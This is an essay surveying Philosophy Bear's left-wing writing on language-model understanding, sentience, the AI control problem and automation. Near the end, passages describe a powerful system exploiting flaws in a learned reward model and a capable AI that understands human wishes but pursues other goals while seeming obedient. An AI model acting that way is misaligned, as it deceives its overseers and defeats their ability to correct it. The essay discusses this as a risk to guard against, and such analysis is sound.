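# Philosophy Bear's left-wing essays on AI risk, automation and language models

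## Who Philosophy Bear is and what the essays cover

Philosophy Bear is the pseudonym of a left-wing writer trained in philosophy, who publishes a Substack newsletter under that name and reposts some of its essays on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often debate the dangers of AI. In the essays on AI, Philosophy Bear argues that language models such as ChatGPT understand more than sceptics think. Philosophy Bear also argues that AI threatens people's jobs and perhaps much more, and that the left would do better to engage with the effective altruists who work on these dangers than to dismiss them.

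The claim about understanding puts the author at odds with many others on the left. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes the view that a chatbot merely autocompletes sentences as deeply embedded in left-wing discussion. It traces the view to academic critics of the technology and cites one social media post expressing it that received more than 70,000 likes.

### The newsletter

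The newsletter was formerly called de Pony Sum. Its tagline lists philosophy, politics, political economy and psychology. *Philosophy bear*, its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, counts 392 issues, all free. The archive shows twelve posts between 15 September and 20 November 2025, or about one every six days, although Reletter classes the newsletter as a daily.

Two of those twelve were about AI. The rest included a defence of fare-dodging by poor people, an argument that speech is often morally on a par with violence, a list of disagreements with the verdicts on a Reddit advice forum, and a note on creatine. The posts got between 7 and 57 likes each, and the two on AI got 23 each, though likes don't measure how many people read them.

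Philosophy Bear comes to AI from philosophy, and AI is one of the author's many interests. In *ChatGPT understands language*, an essay reposted on LessWrong, the author identifies as "a philosopher with an interest in language and AI". When discussing training, the author skips the technical details and offers "my understanding" of how it works.

Philosophy Bear also uses AI. A note at the start of the fare-dodging post says that AI wrote one of its paragraphs, which the author then lightly edited. Asked about research habits, Philosophy Bear said AI was useful for finding material to check but couldn't be trusted to be accurate. One critic, the blogger behind *bear discovers fire*, thinks it inconsistent to fear that AI will wipe out jobs and still use it to illustrate blog posts. The critic considers this a personal and political failing rather than a philosophical one, which seems right,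 since the source of the pictures doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound.

### Some terms

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good. Developers then usually train it further to make it useful, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer.

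The control problem, also called the alignment problem, is the problem of building powerful AI that helps its makers rather than harms them. Philosophy Bear takes the definition from Wikipedia. Much of the worry is about timing, because a badly designed system that is more capable than people are might resist correction. The problem therefore has to be solved before such a system is built.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though people disagree about how much of that range it must cover. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts on LessWrong, Ngo mentions a relatively weak standard, under which AGI is a reliable drop-in replacement for people in typical white-collar jobs. AGI that met this standard could do a great many office jobs, so it is hard to discuss AGI without also discussing employment.

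The rationalist community is the network of writers and readers around LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, many of them worried about AI. Philosophy Bear treats it as a source of practical help as well as a place to argue. When a physics student asked how to get into AI safety research, Philosophy Bear suggested advertising for a supervisor on rationalist and effective altruist sites and asking Alexander to pass the request on.

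Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and it is a major funder of AI safety work. A reader of the newsletter once divided it into six strands:

- the doctrine that well-off people ought to give more of their money away
- charities that move wealth and medical help to poor parts of the world
- animal welfare organisations with a scientific bent
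- research groups outside the universities that look for the most important causes
- the large share of those groups that concentrate on AI
- a surrounding culture of "utilitarian futurism" close to the technology industry

Philosophy Bear called this a fair summary, and broadly supports the movement's work on AI, animals and disease.

### The essays on AI

The main AI essays with a known or approximate date are these.

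- 2022: an essay on Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. The author reposted it on LessWrong around February 2023 as *Republishing an old essay in light of current news on Bing's AI*, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, was behaving erratically and aggressively towards users.
- By early 2023: an essay on the control problem, which sets it beside the trouble that lawyers, philosophers and statisticians have in turning human concepts into exact rules.
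- Around the turn of 2023: *ChatGPT understands language*, which argues that a good enough model of text is also a model of the world that the text describes.
- 24 October 2025: a "Brief comment" on why AI seems bound to cost jobs, which starts from the choice between AI investment being a bubble and its not being one.
- 8 November 2025: "Capitalist strategy when capital doesn't need capitalists anymore", on the redundancy of owners rather than workers.

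In "You're not going to stop AI by pretending to be unimpressed by it", Philosophy Bear attacks the description of language models as "autocomplete on steroids". That essay prompted the reply in *bear discovers fire*. *The current AI strategic landscape*, subtitled "one bear's perspective", is an Effective Altruism Forum post with notes on the politics of AI safety. In "The Agenda", Philosophy Bear asks why ordinary people worry about the largest AI risks while elites mostly do not. The author has also gathered essays on AI into a free collection.

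Philosophy Bear decided to repost on LessWrong the essays that are especially relevant to that community. The selection is broader than that, and includes one essay on how narcissistic the inner voice is and another on the two meanings of "cynical".

### Floating ideas

Philosophy Bear introduced one of the LessWrong reposts by describing it and every other post on the blog as "only very preliminary thoughts". Philosophy Bear wanted to float ideas worth discussing, and worried that the scope of the piece might make it look more self-serious than it was.

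The Lemoine essay, for example, begins with "Just spitballing here" and proposes that LaMDA might contain persons. It argues that the best way to predict what a person would write next may be to simulate the person, and that a sufficiently complex simulation of a person may itself be a person. In three addenda, the author explains in what sense the simulation has to resemble a mind, answers a commenter who pointed out that nobody briefly becomes Napoleon by impersonating him, and finally restates the claim in a weaker form. In this version, LaMDA's simulations differ from real people in degree rather than in kind, and very probably fall short of personhood.

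Philosophy Bear defends writing this way in a post of 54 half-formed philosophical thoughts. *thoughts on bear life*, an appreciative introduction to the newsletter by the blogger who later wrote the critical reply, quotes the defence at length. Philosophy Bear argues that, on important questions, it matters far more that society reaches the right answer than that any one person is right, and that society is more likely to reach it if somebody argues for neglected positions. Philosophy Bear concludes that writers should look for interesting, under-argued positions and put them forward, "even if you're likely wrong", and that a little confirmation bias helps them do so.

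This works well enough as long as other people test the ideas before anyone relies on them, but sometimes readers rely on them first. In "Ask Bear Anything", a thread for reader questions, one person who was deciding what to study wrote that the pieces on AI and jobs had been frightening, and asked which skills to learn. Philosophy Bear called the reply "very tentative advice" and rightly warned that any prediction about which work will be safest should be treated with some skepticism, but the pieces had already frightened the reader.

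The habit also affects how to judge the essays against later events. A prediction offered as a guess counts less for or against the writer, whether it turns out right or wrong. It is fairest to judge the essays by their reasoning and by whether the steps the author treated as solid have held up.

### Ethics and politics

Philosophy Bear holds some commitments more firmly than others, and the later arguments depend on them. When a reader in the same thread asked which school of moral philosophy the author belonged to, Philosophy Bear answered, "I'm a consequentialist." A consequentialist judges actions by their results. Philosophy Bear thinks most questions about the good come down to the welfare of sentient beings (creatures that can feel), although other factors may matter in some circumstances.

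The author considers welfare "an extremely rich notion" and rejects two long-standing theories of it as too simple. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. The author instead adopts an objective list theory, on which several different things make a life better, whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The author does not name these things in the reply, but philosophers who defend such theories usually include knowledge, friendship, achievement and some control over one's own life.

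Suppose a man is happy with his friends, believes he has all the friendship he wants, and never learns that they are all paid to like him. A hedonist has to say his life is going as well as it would with real friends, because it feels the same. An objective list theorist can say he lacks something important.

The list view makes it harder to specify a goal for an AI than the view that pleasure is the only good, which at least suggests a single quantity for a machine to increase. Someone who holds the list view would need to say what belongs on the list, how much each item weighs against the others, and what counts as friendship or autonomy. The essay on the control problem attributes much of the difficulty to concepts like these. The list view also matters for unemployment, though this connection isn't in the thread. If achievement and standing among other people are goods in their own right,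 a worker who loses a job to a machine may lose more than wages, and a payment equal to the wages might not make up for it.

In the thread, Philosophy Bear mentions having "instinctively leftwing sympathies". *The current AI strategic landscape* describes a lifetime of campaigning for greater economic equality and lower emissions, against the joint power of governments and corporations. Philosophy Bear expresses "zero interest in pretending to be conservative" to win allies on AI safety. The post also says that conservatives should not have to pretend to be leftists.

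A reader asked Philosophy Bear whether speeding up capitalism could get the world beyond it. The author answered that faster technological growth is wise, apart from concerns about AGI and some biotechnology, but that people often wrongly equate faster technology with faster capitalism. The reader also asked about the early work of Nick Land, a philosopher known for accelerationism, the idea that people should push capitalism and its technologies onward instead of restraining them. Philosophy Bear claimed to know little about Land.

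The brief reply doesn't spell out the distinction between technology and capitalism, but it is easy to fill in. Technology determines how much people can make from a given amount of labour and material. Capitalism is a way of settling who owns the equipment, who decides how to use it and who keeps the proceeds. A government can speed up technology without extending capitalism by paying for vaccine research and giving the results away. If it sells its water company to investors, it extends capitalism, but the sale doesn't change the technology.

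Defenders of markets will object that the separation is clearer in theory than in history, because competition for profit has driven a great deal of invention, and slowing the competition would slow the invention. The examples above show only that the two can be separated in particular cases, which doesn't answer the objection. AI is also hard to fit into the distinction, because private companies build the most powerful systems largely with investors' money. *The current AI strategic landscape* itself describes corporations and governments as increasingly in favour of accelerating AI. It criticises companies for cutting safety funding and opposing serious regulation, though it calls Anthropic "notably less bad than the others".

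So the exception for AGI matters a great deal. It is a brief qualification in the thread but closer to a policy in the forum post, where a pause on AI is the preferred outcome and lesser gains are acceptable if a pause is out of reach. Someone who wants technology to move faster gives up some of that progress, at least for a time, by holding AGI back for safety. A system that could do the full range of human intellectual work could do scientific research, which would speed up medicine, energy and most other fields. A consequentialist therefore has to count delayed medical treatments as well as prevented disasters.

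## Do language models understand what they say?

Philosophy Bear first argued that language models understand something about the world in a 2019 essay, *Recent advances in Natural Language Processing*, three years before ChatGPT. OpenAI had recently released GPT-2, an early language model, and programs that learned from text were suddenly passing tests of common sense. Philosophy Bear had expected computers to need something like sight and hearing before they could pass such tests, and wrote the essay partly to explain why that expectation was wrong.

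One of the tests was the Winograd schema, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In one example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, and "they" means the councillors. If "fear" becomes "advocate", "they" means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't settle the meaning in either version, so answering seems to require some knowledge of councils and protests. Philosophy Bear recalled that as late as 2018, big progress on such sentences looked as if it might be decades away. By 2019, computers scored nearly as well as humans.

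Philosophy Bear argues that patterns in the use of words are isomorphic to patterns in the world, meaning that relations among words line up with relations among things, so a good enough statistical model of the words is implicitly a model of the things. A note added in 2022 cites Word2vec, which records only which words tend to occur near which others but still captures a lot about how things are related. Researchers have also translated between languages by comparing such patterns, without using any text that existed in both languages.

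Chess is a clearer example. The blogger Scott Alexander had reported on training GPT-2 to play from written records of games. The model never saw a board, but the rules of chess restrict which moves can come next, so a program that learns the "grammar" of the notation also learns the rules. Philosophy Bear did not know whether GPT-2 could analyse a position or had only memorised openings, and admitted that ordinary language is a much less precise guide to things like sheep and pine cones than chess notation is to chess.

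### Is modelling transitive?

When reposting the essay on LessWrong, Philosophy Bear quoted a tidier version of the argument and called it almost the same in wording. It comes from *The Limit of Language Models*, by a LessWrong writer called DragonGod:

1. Modelling is transitive: a model of a model of something is itself a model of that thing.
2. Language models reality.
3. GPT-3 (the successor to GPT-2) models language.

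It follows that GPT-3 models the external world. DragonGod didn't claim to have invented the argument, and reported being persuaded by similar arguments no later than July 2020. Philosophy Bear had called the point "far from original" in 2019.

DragonGod illustrates the second premise with the sentence "dogs are mammals", which appears in text more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. A program that learns to predict text will therefore give "mammals" a higher probability than "reptiles" after the words "dogs are". A fact about animals has thus shaped the program through what people write.

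As it stands, though, the first premise is false. A model of a model keeps a fact only if both steps preserve it. A table of letter frequencies models English text in one respect, and English text describes dogs, but nobody could learn anything about dogs from the table, because it omits the order of the letters, which held that information.

Correlation is similar. If X and Y have a correlation of *r*, and Y and Z have a correlation of *s*, the lowest possible correlation between X and Z is *rs* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²)). When *r* and *s* are both 0.7, this is −0.02, so X and Z may be uncorrelated. The minimum rises to about 0.8 when both are 0.95.

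Philosophy Bear's later statement of the argument requires each model to be "sufficiently faithful", a condition missing from DragonGod's version. This condition repairs the premise but shifts most of the burden of proof to the other two premises, because a defender of the argument must now show that language is faithful enough to the world and that the program is faithful enough to language.

The link between the program and language looks stronger than the link between language and the world. Training rewards the program for predicting the next word, and it would predict badly if it discarded word order or what it had learned about dogs. Philosophy Bear concedes in a footnote that only true sentences mirror the world, and replies that most of what people say is at least roughly true. But people also choose which truths to mention. They write about black sheep far out of proportion to their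 number, because hardly anyone bothers to mention that a sheep is white. A program that counted only neighbouring words might represent sheep as usually black. One that also learned from farming manuals and from the use of "black sheep" for disreputable relatives could correct the mistake, so how well a program mirrors the world depends heavily on how rich a set of patterns it keeps.

DragonGod also acknowledges that all the text humanity has written might fit many possible worlds, of which ours is only one. A commenter on *The Limit of Language Models* objected that the training text is a jumble of contradictory opinions and might yield only a model of nonsense on the internet. Someone replied that a lot of text simply reports facts, and that style and presentation often distinguish fact from fiction. That seems right for log files and research findings, but less so for propaganda, which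 is often written to look like reporting.

### Marcus, deBoer and the machine that watches films

Philosophy Bear returned to the subject after ChatGPT appeared, in *ChatGPT understands language* (headed *The case for GPT understanding language, by way of understanding the world*). The essay argues against the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had called GPT "a glorified spreadsheet" for predicting words, and the essayist Freddie deBoer. DeBoer granted that ChatGPT passes Winograd's test, but argued that it does so by association alone and that no theory of the world "resides" anywhere in it.

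Philosophy Bear accepts that GPT predicts the next token but denies that this rules out understanding, because anyone who has a detailed model of something and can use it to solve difficult problems about it usually understands it to some degree. This is a functional standard, based on what a system can do with what it has learned. Critics who think understanding also requires conscious experience, or contact with the things words refer to, will reject this standard, and the argument about modelling gives them no reason to accept it.

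The essay's best device is an imaginary program called VisionPredictor, which learns to predict the next frame of what it sees. Philosophy Bear rewrites deBoer's paragraph so that it describes associations between patches of colour, and expects readers to find the result absurd, since a program that good at predicting frames has surely worked out something about chairs and trees. Patches of colour mean no more in themselves than words do, so Philosophy Bear asks why a learner should be able to infer a world from colours but not from words. Philosophy Bear suspects that intuition misleads people because they imagine learning from very little text. Someone who hears only that all qubos are shrimbos and all shrimbos are tubis learns nothing about any of them, but that is poor evidence about what a learner could infer from billions of words.

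Several LessWrong readers were unconvinced. One said that what looks like a rock still looks like a rock as you walk around it, and that you can pick it up or drop it to make sure. Handling the rock doesn't distinguish the two cases, since VisionPredictor can't touch anything either. The reader's better point was that sight leads fairly directly to rocks, whereas text reaches a learner through human minds. A learner that didn't know people existed would receive the training text as meaningless tokens, and the reader questioned why a model of human beings and their world would be the simplest way to make sense of them. A Markov model, which predicts each token from the few before it, would be far simpler.

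Part of an answer is in the essay, where Philosophy Bear wrote that training will push GPT towards a model of the world if that is the only viable way to predict the next word accurately enough. The reader's example of a simpler rival fails because training rewards accuracy more directly than simplicity, and a model that looks back only a few words will soon lose track of a long sentence, let alone a story. The worry behind the example remains, though, because argument alone can't rule out a program that predicts well by using thousands of unrelated tricks that never add up to a model of the world.

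Another reader had asked ChatGPT about an imaginary living room. It correctly answered that a two-foot cube would fit in a corner and would block the view in front of a television. It also put the cube under a coffee table, but later gave the table's height as half a metre, which is too low for the cube to fit. Asked what would happen if a 1 kg cube thrown at 4 metres per second hit a 10 kg table, ChatGPT chose the correct formula for momentum but got 4 metres per second instead of about 0.36. The reader compared the model's picture of the room to a dream in which objects exist but have unreliable physical properties. As another commenter put it, mistakes like these are good evidence that a model of the world is inaccurate, but not that it is absent.

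### "Autocomplete on steroids"

"You're not going to stop AI by pretending to be unimpressed by it" takes the same case to people who dismiss the technology. As quoted in *bear discovers fire*, on the blog Velcro City, Philosophy Bear has four complaints about the phrase "autocomplete on steroids":

- It misdescribes a model that has gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- It misses the discovery that next-word prediction, with very little setup, can produce useful behaviour such as answering hard reasoning questions.
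- It gives people false confidence that they know what is going on inside the model, which may contain a model of the world as well as of the next word.
- It will be no comfort once the thing it describes has replaced everyone who works by receiving text and responding with text.

Philosophy Bear also appealed to rising benchmark scores, and asked what numbers it would take for readers to treat the technology as serious.

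The Velcro City blogger conceded the complaint about human feedback but suspected that ordinary autocomplete learns from feedback too. The blogger professed to know nothing about what happens inside the model and doubted that a philosopher knew any better. At most, the blogger argued, a language model models language as people use it, and language is contested, always changing and "not a very good map" of the world. The blogger's professed ignorance supports Philosophy Bear's complaint that the phrase makes people think they know. But it doesn't support Philosophy Bear's other claim, that past a certain point, predicting the next word requires some functional understanding of the world. The objection about maps is the familiar worry about the second premise.

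The blogger objected to the benchmark evidence on several grounds. Progress often follows an S-curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the end, so anyone in the middle will mistake it for an exponential. Benchmarks also resemble IQ tests, which the blogger thinks measure only skill at IQ tests, and the companies both write the questions and grade the answers. Finally, praise helps the technology, because the more people play with these systems, the more convinced they become that the systems are powerful and inevitable.

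The blogger admitted that "autocomplete on steroids" may be scientifically and philosophically inaccurate, but valued it as an everyday metaphor that can rouse opposition among non-experts. If the phrase is worth using because it works, its truth hardly matters. This is a large concession, because Philosophy Bear's complaints were mostly about whether the phrase was true.

A commenter named Mark thought the remark about playing with the systems supported the opposite conclusion. He argued that if people who look closely at something consistently come away impressed, that is a reason to suspect it really is impressive. It is some reason, but people who spend hours with a chatbot may have liked it to begin with, and companies can build products to impress. Measurements that don't depend on anyone's impressions or on the companies' own tests would be better.

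Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey academic tests of language models and report that the best models match or surpass people on many complex reasoning problems, including tests of logic, analogy and working out what other people believe. They also warn that a model can pass a test for the wrong reasons, for instance because the questions appeared in its training data. Researchers check for this by making small changes to familiar puzzles. Some models that could solve advanced mathematical problems still made mistakes on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

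The complaint that firms test their own models doesn't apply to tests set by outsiders, though the comparison with IQ tests is still partly persuasive. Progress may yet level off, as S-curves eventually do, but an objection that gives no date can never be proved wrong. Philosophy Bear was therefore right to tell readers to be impressed by what the models can do. Whether they understand is a separate question, since a chess engine can beat any grandmaster and few people would conclude from this that it knows what a bishop is.

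### Looking inside the models

The best evidence on understanding comes from researchers who examine what happens inside a model. Millière and Buckner also survey this work, and they warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring that because training rewards a model for predicting tokens, that is all it does. Natural selection favors animals that leave offspring, but it doesn't follow that leaving offspring is all they do. Philosophy Bear makes the same complaint about the phrase "autocomplete on steroids".

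Avoiding the fallacy keeps the question open but doesn't answer it. Millière and Buckner say that showing a model represents some feature requires evidence that its internal state carries information about the feature and that the model uses this information. For example, the words "The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are" rather than "is". Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read from the model's internal state whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the state contains that information, but the model might not use it. So researchers also erase the information and check whether the model starts getting its verbs wrong, which it does. A genuine representation must also be capable of being wrong, and explaining how it could be wrong requires some account of what the state is supposed to track.

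The clearest success involves Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could then read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a piece on one square, the model went on to choose moves that were legal on the altered board. DeBoer said there was no place in ChatGPT where a theory of the world resides, but this much smaller model did contain a representation of the board. The result is better evidence for the point Philosophy Bear made with the chess example.

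Further work complicated the result by suggesting that Othello-GPT tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than one consistent procedure. This is close to what remained of the simplicity objection. A model can therefore meet a modest definition of having a world model but lack the coherence that the phrase suggests. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves to choose between them, although a different team found that a chess model had learned to look several moves ahead.

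Othello is a closed world with exact rules, and Millière and Buckner acknowledge that it is still controversial whether ordinary language models mirror the structure of the real world in the same way. In some attempts to find a general marker of truth inside these models, probes that had learned to pick out true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, which suggests that they were detecting something other than truth.

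Millière, in work with Mollo, also gives human feedback a larger role than Philosophy Bear does. On their view, next-word prediction may not by itself give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because it only requires them to track text. Further training that rewards factual accuracy can supply that function. If so, the argument from transitivity would place understanding mainly in the wrong stage of training. The brief complaint about human feedback, which the Velcro City blogger dropped without defending, would then be the more important point. The same account makes sight and a body neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, which supports Philosophy Bear against critics who insist on them.

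None of this will persuade people who think understanding requires more than function. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, and Searle concludes that carrying out a program isn't enough for understanding. Philosophy Bear replied in 2019 that the argument has no clear bearing on what AI can do. That is correct, and it is why high test scores can't refute Searle. Philosophy Bear added that much of the story's force comes from picturing the room as a lookup table, and that a room that built a model of the world might deserve more credit. Language models aren't lookup tables, since they produce text that isn't in their training data. But Searle's instructions could describe any program, including one with a model of the world, so the reply weakens the intuition behind his argument but doesn't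 answer it.

By Philosophy Bear's functional standard, it is reasonable to say that current models have partial and uneven understanding. The transitivity argument makes this plausible, and the experiments support it more strongly.

### Sentience

A system could understand a great deal in this sense without feeling anything, and a newborn baby presumably feels far more than it understands. Philosophy Bear discusses sentience separately, in the essay on Blake Lemoine. Google had asked Lemoine to check LaMDA for harmful biases, as Gorr recounts in *AI & Human Interaction*. The Washington Post reported his claim that LaMDA was sentient on 11 June 2022.

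Sydney's behaviour in early 2023 led people to argue about whether it was ethical to keep running the chatbot. Philosophy Bear was inclined to agree that Sydney felt nothing, but thought that "it only predicts the next token" was too quick a reason. Building on the earlier argument, Philosophy Bear proposed that predicting a writer may involve simulating one. If the program can hold a model of the world, perhaps it can also hold a model of the person writing. Philosophy Bear drew support from a popular psychological theory that people predict each other's behaviour by roughly simulating each other's minds, as a language model might also do.

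In another version, *Regarding Blake Lemoine’s claim that LaMDA is ‘sentient’, he might be right*, Philosophy Bear calls the simulated characters "persons lite" and admits that the positive case rests mostly on "the poverty of imagination", meaning that it is hard to think how else a program could produce such complicated behaviour. This is a weak argument, as the author says. DragonGod, who took the same possibility seriously, accepted that a program might predict everything a conscious being writes without creating anything conscious.

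Philosophy Bear also sets sentience aside at the start of the essay as too elusive and asks about personhood instead. This matters more than it may seem, because Philosophy Bear's own ethics centres on the welfare of sentient beings, so the case for or against running Sydney depends mainly on whether anything in it can feel. Even if a simulated author had components that work like beliefs and desires, whether it felt anything would still be an open question.

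A chatbot's statements about itself can't settle the question either. Philosophy Bear saw nothing special in LaMDA's claim to be a person, and a reader added that a model describing itself is mostly playing a character, which is shaped by its training and prompt and only loosely connected to how the model works.

Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some hold that consciousness depends on the workings of living bodies. Others think a machine could be conscious, but that present language models lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. Engineers might add these features, so the doubt may not extend to later systems. By contrast, in a survey of American adults published in 2024, 67% attributed at least some consciousness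 to ChatGPT, and those who used it more often attributed more. The survey can't establish whether use led to the belief or the belief led to use, but it suggests that being impressed by a chatbot after long use is a poor guide to whether it feels anything.

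## AI risk, the left, and the rationalist and effective altruist movements

In *The AI Control Problem in a wider intellectual context*, Philosophy Bear explains why it may not be easy to tell a powerful language model to be helpful, even if language models understand part of what people write. The essay begins with a genie that means no harm but carries out every wish to the letter and in the most direct way possible. Someone who wishes for a tonne of gold gets it on top of them, or inside them.

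The wisher can see at once that this isn't what they wanted, but wording the wish safely is much harder. "Put the gold next to me" would still let the genie drop the gold through the floor, and a wish that ruled that out would still let the genie steal it from somebody else.

Philosophy Bear calls a concept "thick" if people can fairly easily tell whether something falls under it but can't write rules that would sort the cases mechanically. Examples include "what I really want", flourishing, autonomy and rights, and anyone who wants to describe a good outcome from AI will need concepts like these. The author calls the general difficulty the conceptual richness problem. People can try to spell the concepts out in full, which the author considers quixotic, or find a way to manage without doing so.

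On this account, the control problem is one case of a much older problem that people in several other fields have long dealt with. Philosophy Bear wanted people in those fields to talk to each other.

### The same trouble in other fields

Philosophers have spent, by Philosophy Bear's estimate, hundreds of thousands of person-years looking for exact definitions of concepts such as knowledge, beauty and causation, without success. Even "bachelor" is hard to define. The usual definition is an unmarried adult man, but it's unclear whether the pope is a bachelor, or a man who has lived with the same partner for thirty years and has twelve children with her. Philosophy Bear concludes that nearly all concepts are thick.

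Philosophers' failure to find reasonably short lists of conditions suggests only that no such lists exist. An algorithm can be any length, though, and nobody has to write it by hand. A trained neural network, for example, is an algorithm with billions of numbers in it. The control problem essay first says that capturing a thick concept in an algorithm is very difficult or impossible, but at the end it says only that people probably can't write out such a procedure themselves.

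Early AI researchers tried to write out the procedures, building what is now called symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules. Philosophy Bear tells a joke about someone who can't see why self-driving cars keep hitting things, since a programmer could just tell the car not to hit something if it is about to. But the car's camera supplies only a grid of colours, and the programmer would need rules for identifying a pedestrian from them. Symbolic AI did well on toy problems and some important ones, such as diagnosing diseases, but most of the world was too complex for it. Philosophy Bear, who admits to knowing little computer science, thinks this was one reason researchers turned to machine learning.

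Statisticians face the problem when they try to answer an ordinary question with a single number. Philosophy Bear had published figures showing that the average wage of American production and non-supervisory workers, adjusted for inflation, hadn't risen since 1964. Critics objected that the figures left out benefits such as health insurance. They could also have raised Simpson's paradox, in which every group does better while the overall average stays the same. Suppose 80% of workers earn $20 an hour and 20% earn $10, for an average of $18. If both groups get a $2 rise but the split changes to 60% and 40%, the average is still $18.

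Philosophy Bear preferred the average to the separate figures because the question was whether the working class as a whole has had a bad half-century, but neither is the single correct measure. Statisticians usually handle such choices by running the calculation in many ways, checking whether the answers agree, and then using their judgement. AI developers could similarly score a plan against several descriptions of what people want and reject it if any gives a bad score. This would catch some mistakes, but not those that all the descriptions share.

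### The Speluncean Explorers

Lawyers rely on judgement more openly. Legislators use words like "reasonable" because they can't list every case in advance, and Philosophy Bear calls this constructive ambiguity. Its drawbacks are that people can't always know beforehand what the law requires, and that judges, whom voters often can't remove, make some of the law.

The author's main example is a case that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller invented in 1949. A landslide traps five explorers in a cave, and they learn by radio that they will probably starve before anyone can reach them. They decide to kill and eat one of the party and throw dice to choose the victim. Rescuers save the other four, who are convicted of murder and appeal to the Supreme Court of Newgarth in the year 4300. The statute reads, "Whoever shall willfully take the life of another shall be punished by death."

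Most readers take the wording to be clear, so that the judges have to choose between the law and mercy. Conservative commentators often say that the judges must apply the law even when the result is tragic. Philosophy Bear answers with an argument from left-wing legal scholars:

1. The executioner who kills the explorers also wilfully takes a life.
2. Read literally, the statute therefore requires the state to execute the executioner, then the executioner's executioner, and so on.
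3. No conservative commentator has ever read it that way.
4. So the conservatives, too, interpret the statute in the light of its purpose and their own values.
5. The two sides therefore disagree only about how far to depart from the literal words, and no obvious stopping point separates them. The conservatives might as well go a little further and spare four more or less blameless men.

The argument is convincing up to the fourth step. Philosophy Bear considers one objection to the fifth, based on what the legislators intended. They clearly didn't intend executioners to die, but they had probably never thought about starving explorers, so they intended nothing either way.

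Conservatives have a better reply, which is that the statute itself requires the execution and would contradict itself if it also punished the executioner. No law required the explorers to kill anyone. This gives conservatives a way to limit exceptions that doesn't depend on sympathy for the accused, but it doesn't cover self-defence, which one of Fuller's fictional judges raises. Someone who kills an attacker does so wilfully and without orders, and hardly anyone would want that person hanged. A conservative who accepts this exception is again reading something into the statute that isn't there. Philosophy Bear sides with the left-wing scholars but concedes that a reading loose enough to free the explorers might be too loose in the long run.

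The legislators of Newgarth could no doubt have said what they wanted in any particular case, but they still wrote a law that, taken literally, would require executing one executioner after another. A machine that interpreted the law literally would enforce it that way.

Fuller's case also shows a weakness in the definition of a thick concept, which the author partly admits. The definition assumes that people can recognise the instances, but Fuller's five judges split two against two, with one refusing to decide, so the convictions stood. When people disagree about the cases, a machine that perfectly reproduced human judgement would also reproduce the disagreement.

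### What changes when machines learn the concepts

Machine learning avoids much of the difficulty with the genie. A current chatbot asked how to give someone a tonne of gold is unlikely to suggest dropping it on them. Philosophy Bear compares the conceptual richness problem to teaching: a teacher who can't define "alive" gives the pupil a rough rule, warns of exceptions and goes through examples until the pupil gradually gets the idea. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers without defining what makes an answer helpful, a program learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the program scores highly. The method only requires people to recognise cases, which they can do with thick concepts.

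But the program learns only an approximation, and a powerful system may find the places where that approximation fails. Suppose the program wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. If a system searches through a million bad plans, the program will approve about 100 of them, and some of those may score higher than any good plan. People also have to be able to tell whether a result is good, which is easier with a pile of gold than with a plan to reorganise a country's economy.

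A LessWrong reader asked whether the essay's author knew of the work on natural abstractions. Its proponents suspect that the world's structure leads many kinds of learner to the same concepts, so a machine might arrive at "tree", and perhaps even "flourishing", without anyone defining them. If so, its concepts would probably match ours in unfamiliar cases too. The reader also linked to a dissenting post, which argued that there are too many natural abstractions. In that case, a machine could learn a natural concept slightly different from the one we meant.

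Philosophy Bear was reminded of reference magnetism, the idea in the philosophy of language that some properties are more natural than others and that our words tend to refer to the more natural ones. "Green" means green, rather than "green until 2050 and blue afterwards", although everything anyone has so far called green fits both descriptions. This may explain why people mean the same thing by a word, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine will find the same properties natural.

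Another commenter pointed out that philosophers already used the term "thick concept". They usually mean a concept that both describes and evaluates, such as "cruel" or "brave", so "bachelor" is thick in Philosophy Bear's sense but not in theirs. Some philosophers, notably John McDowell, have argued that nobody could reliably pick out cruel acts without understanding why cruelty matters to the people who use the word. If they are right, a machine that applied the word well would need some grasp of human values.

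A model that understood our values still wouldn't have to share them. It could be excellent at predicting which actions people would call cruel and have no tendency to avoid them, just as a con artist may understand exactly what a lonely pensioner wants and use that knowledge to rob him. The genie was dangerous because it didn't understand the wish. A more capable system might understand the wish perfectly and pursue something else. Better understanding would then make it more dangerous, because it would know how to seem obedient. Philosophy Bear's essay is mostly about the difficulty of saying what we want, so it is less helpful for understanding this second danger.

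The constitution that Anthropic published in 2026 for its model Claude deals with both. Like a legal system, it relies heavily on judgement. It mostly explains values and the reasons for them instead of listing rules, but it includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of causing mass casualties. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, partly because training might have given the model bad values without anyone realising.

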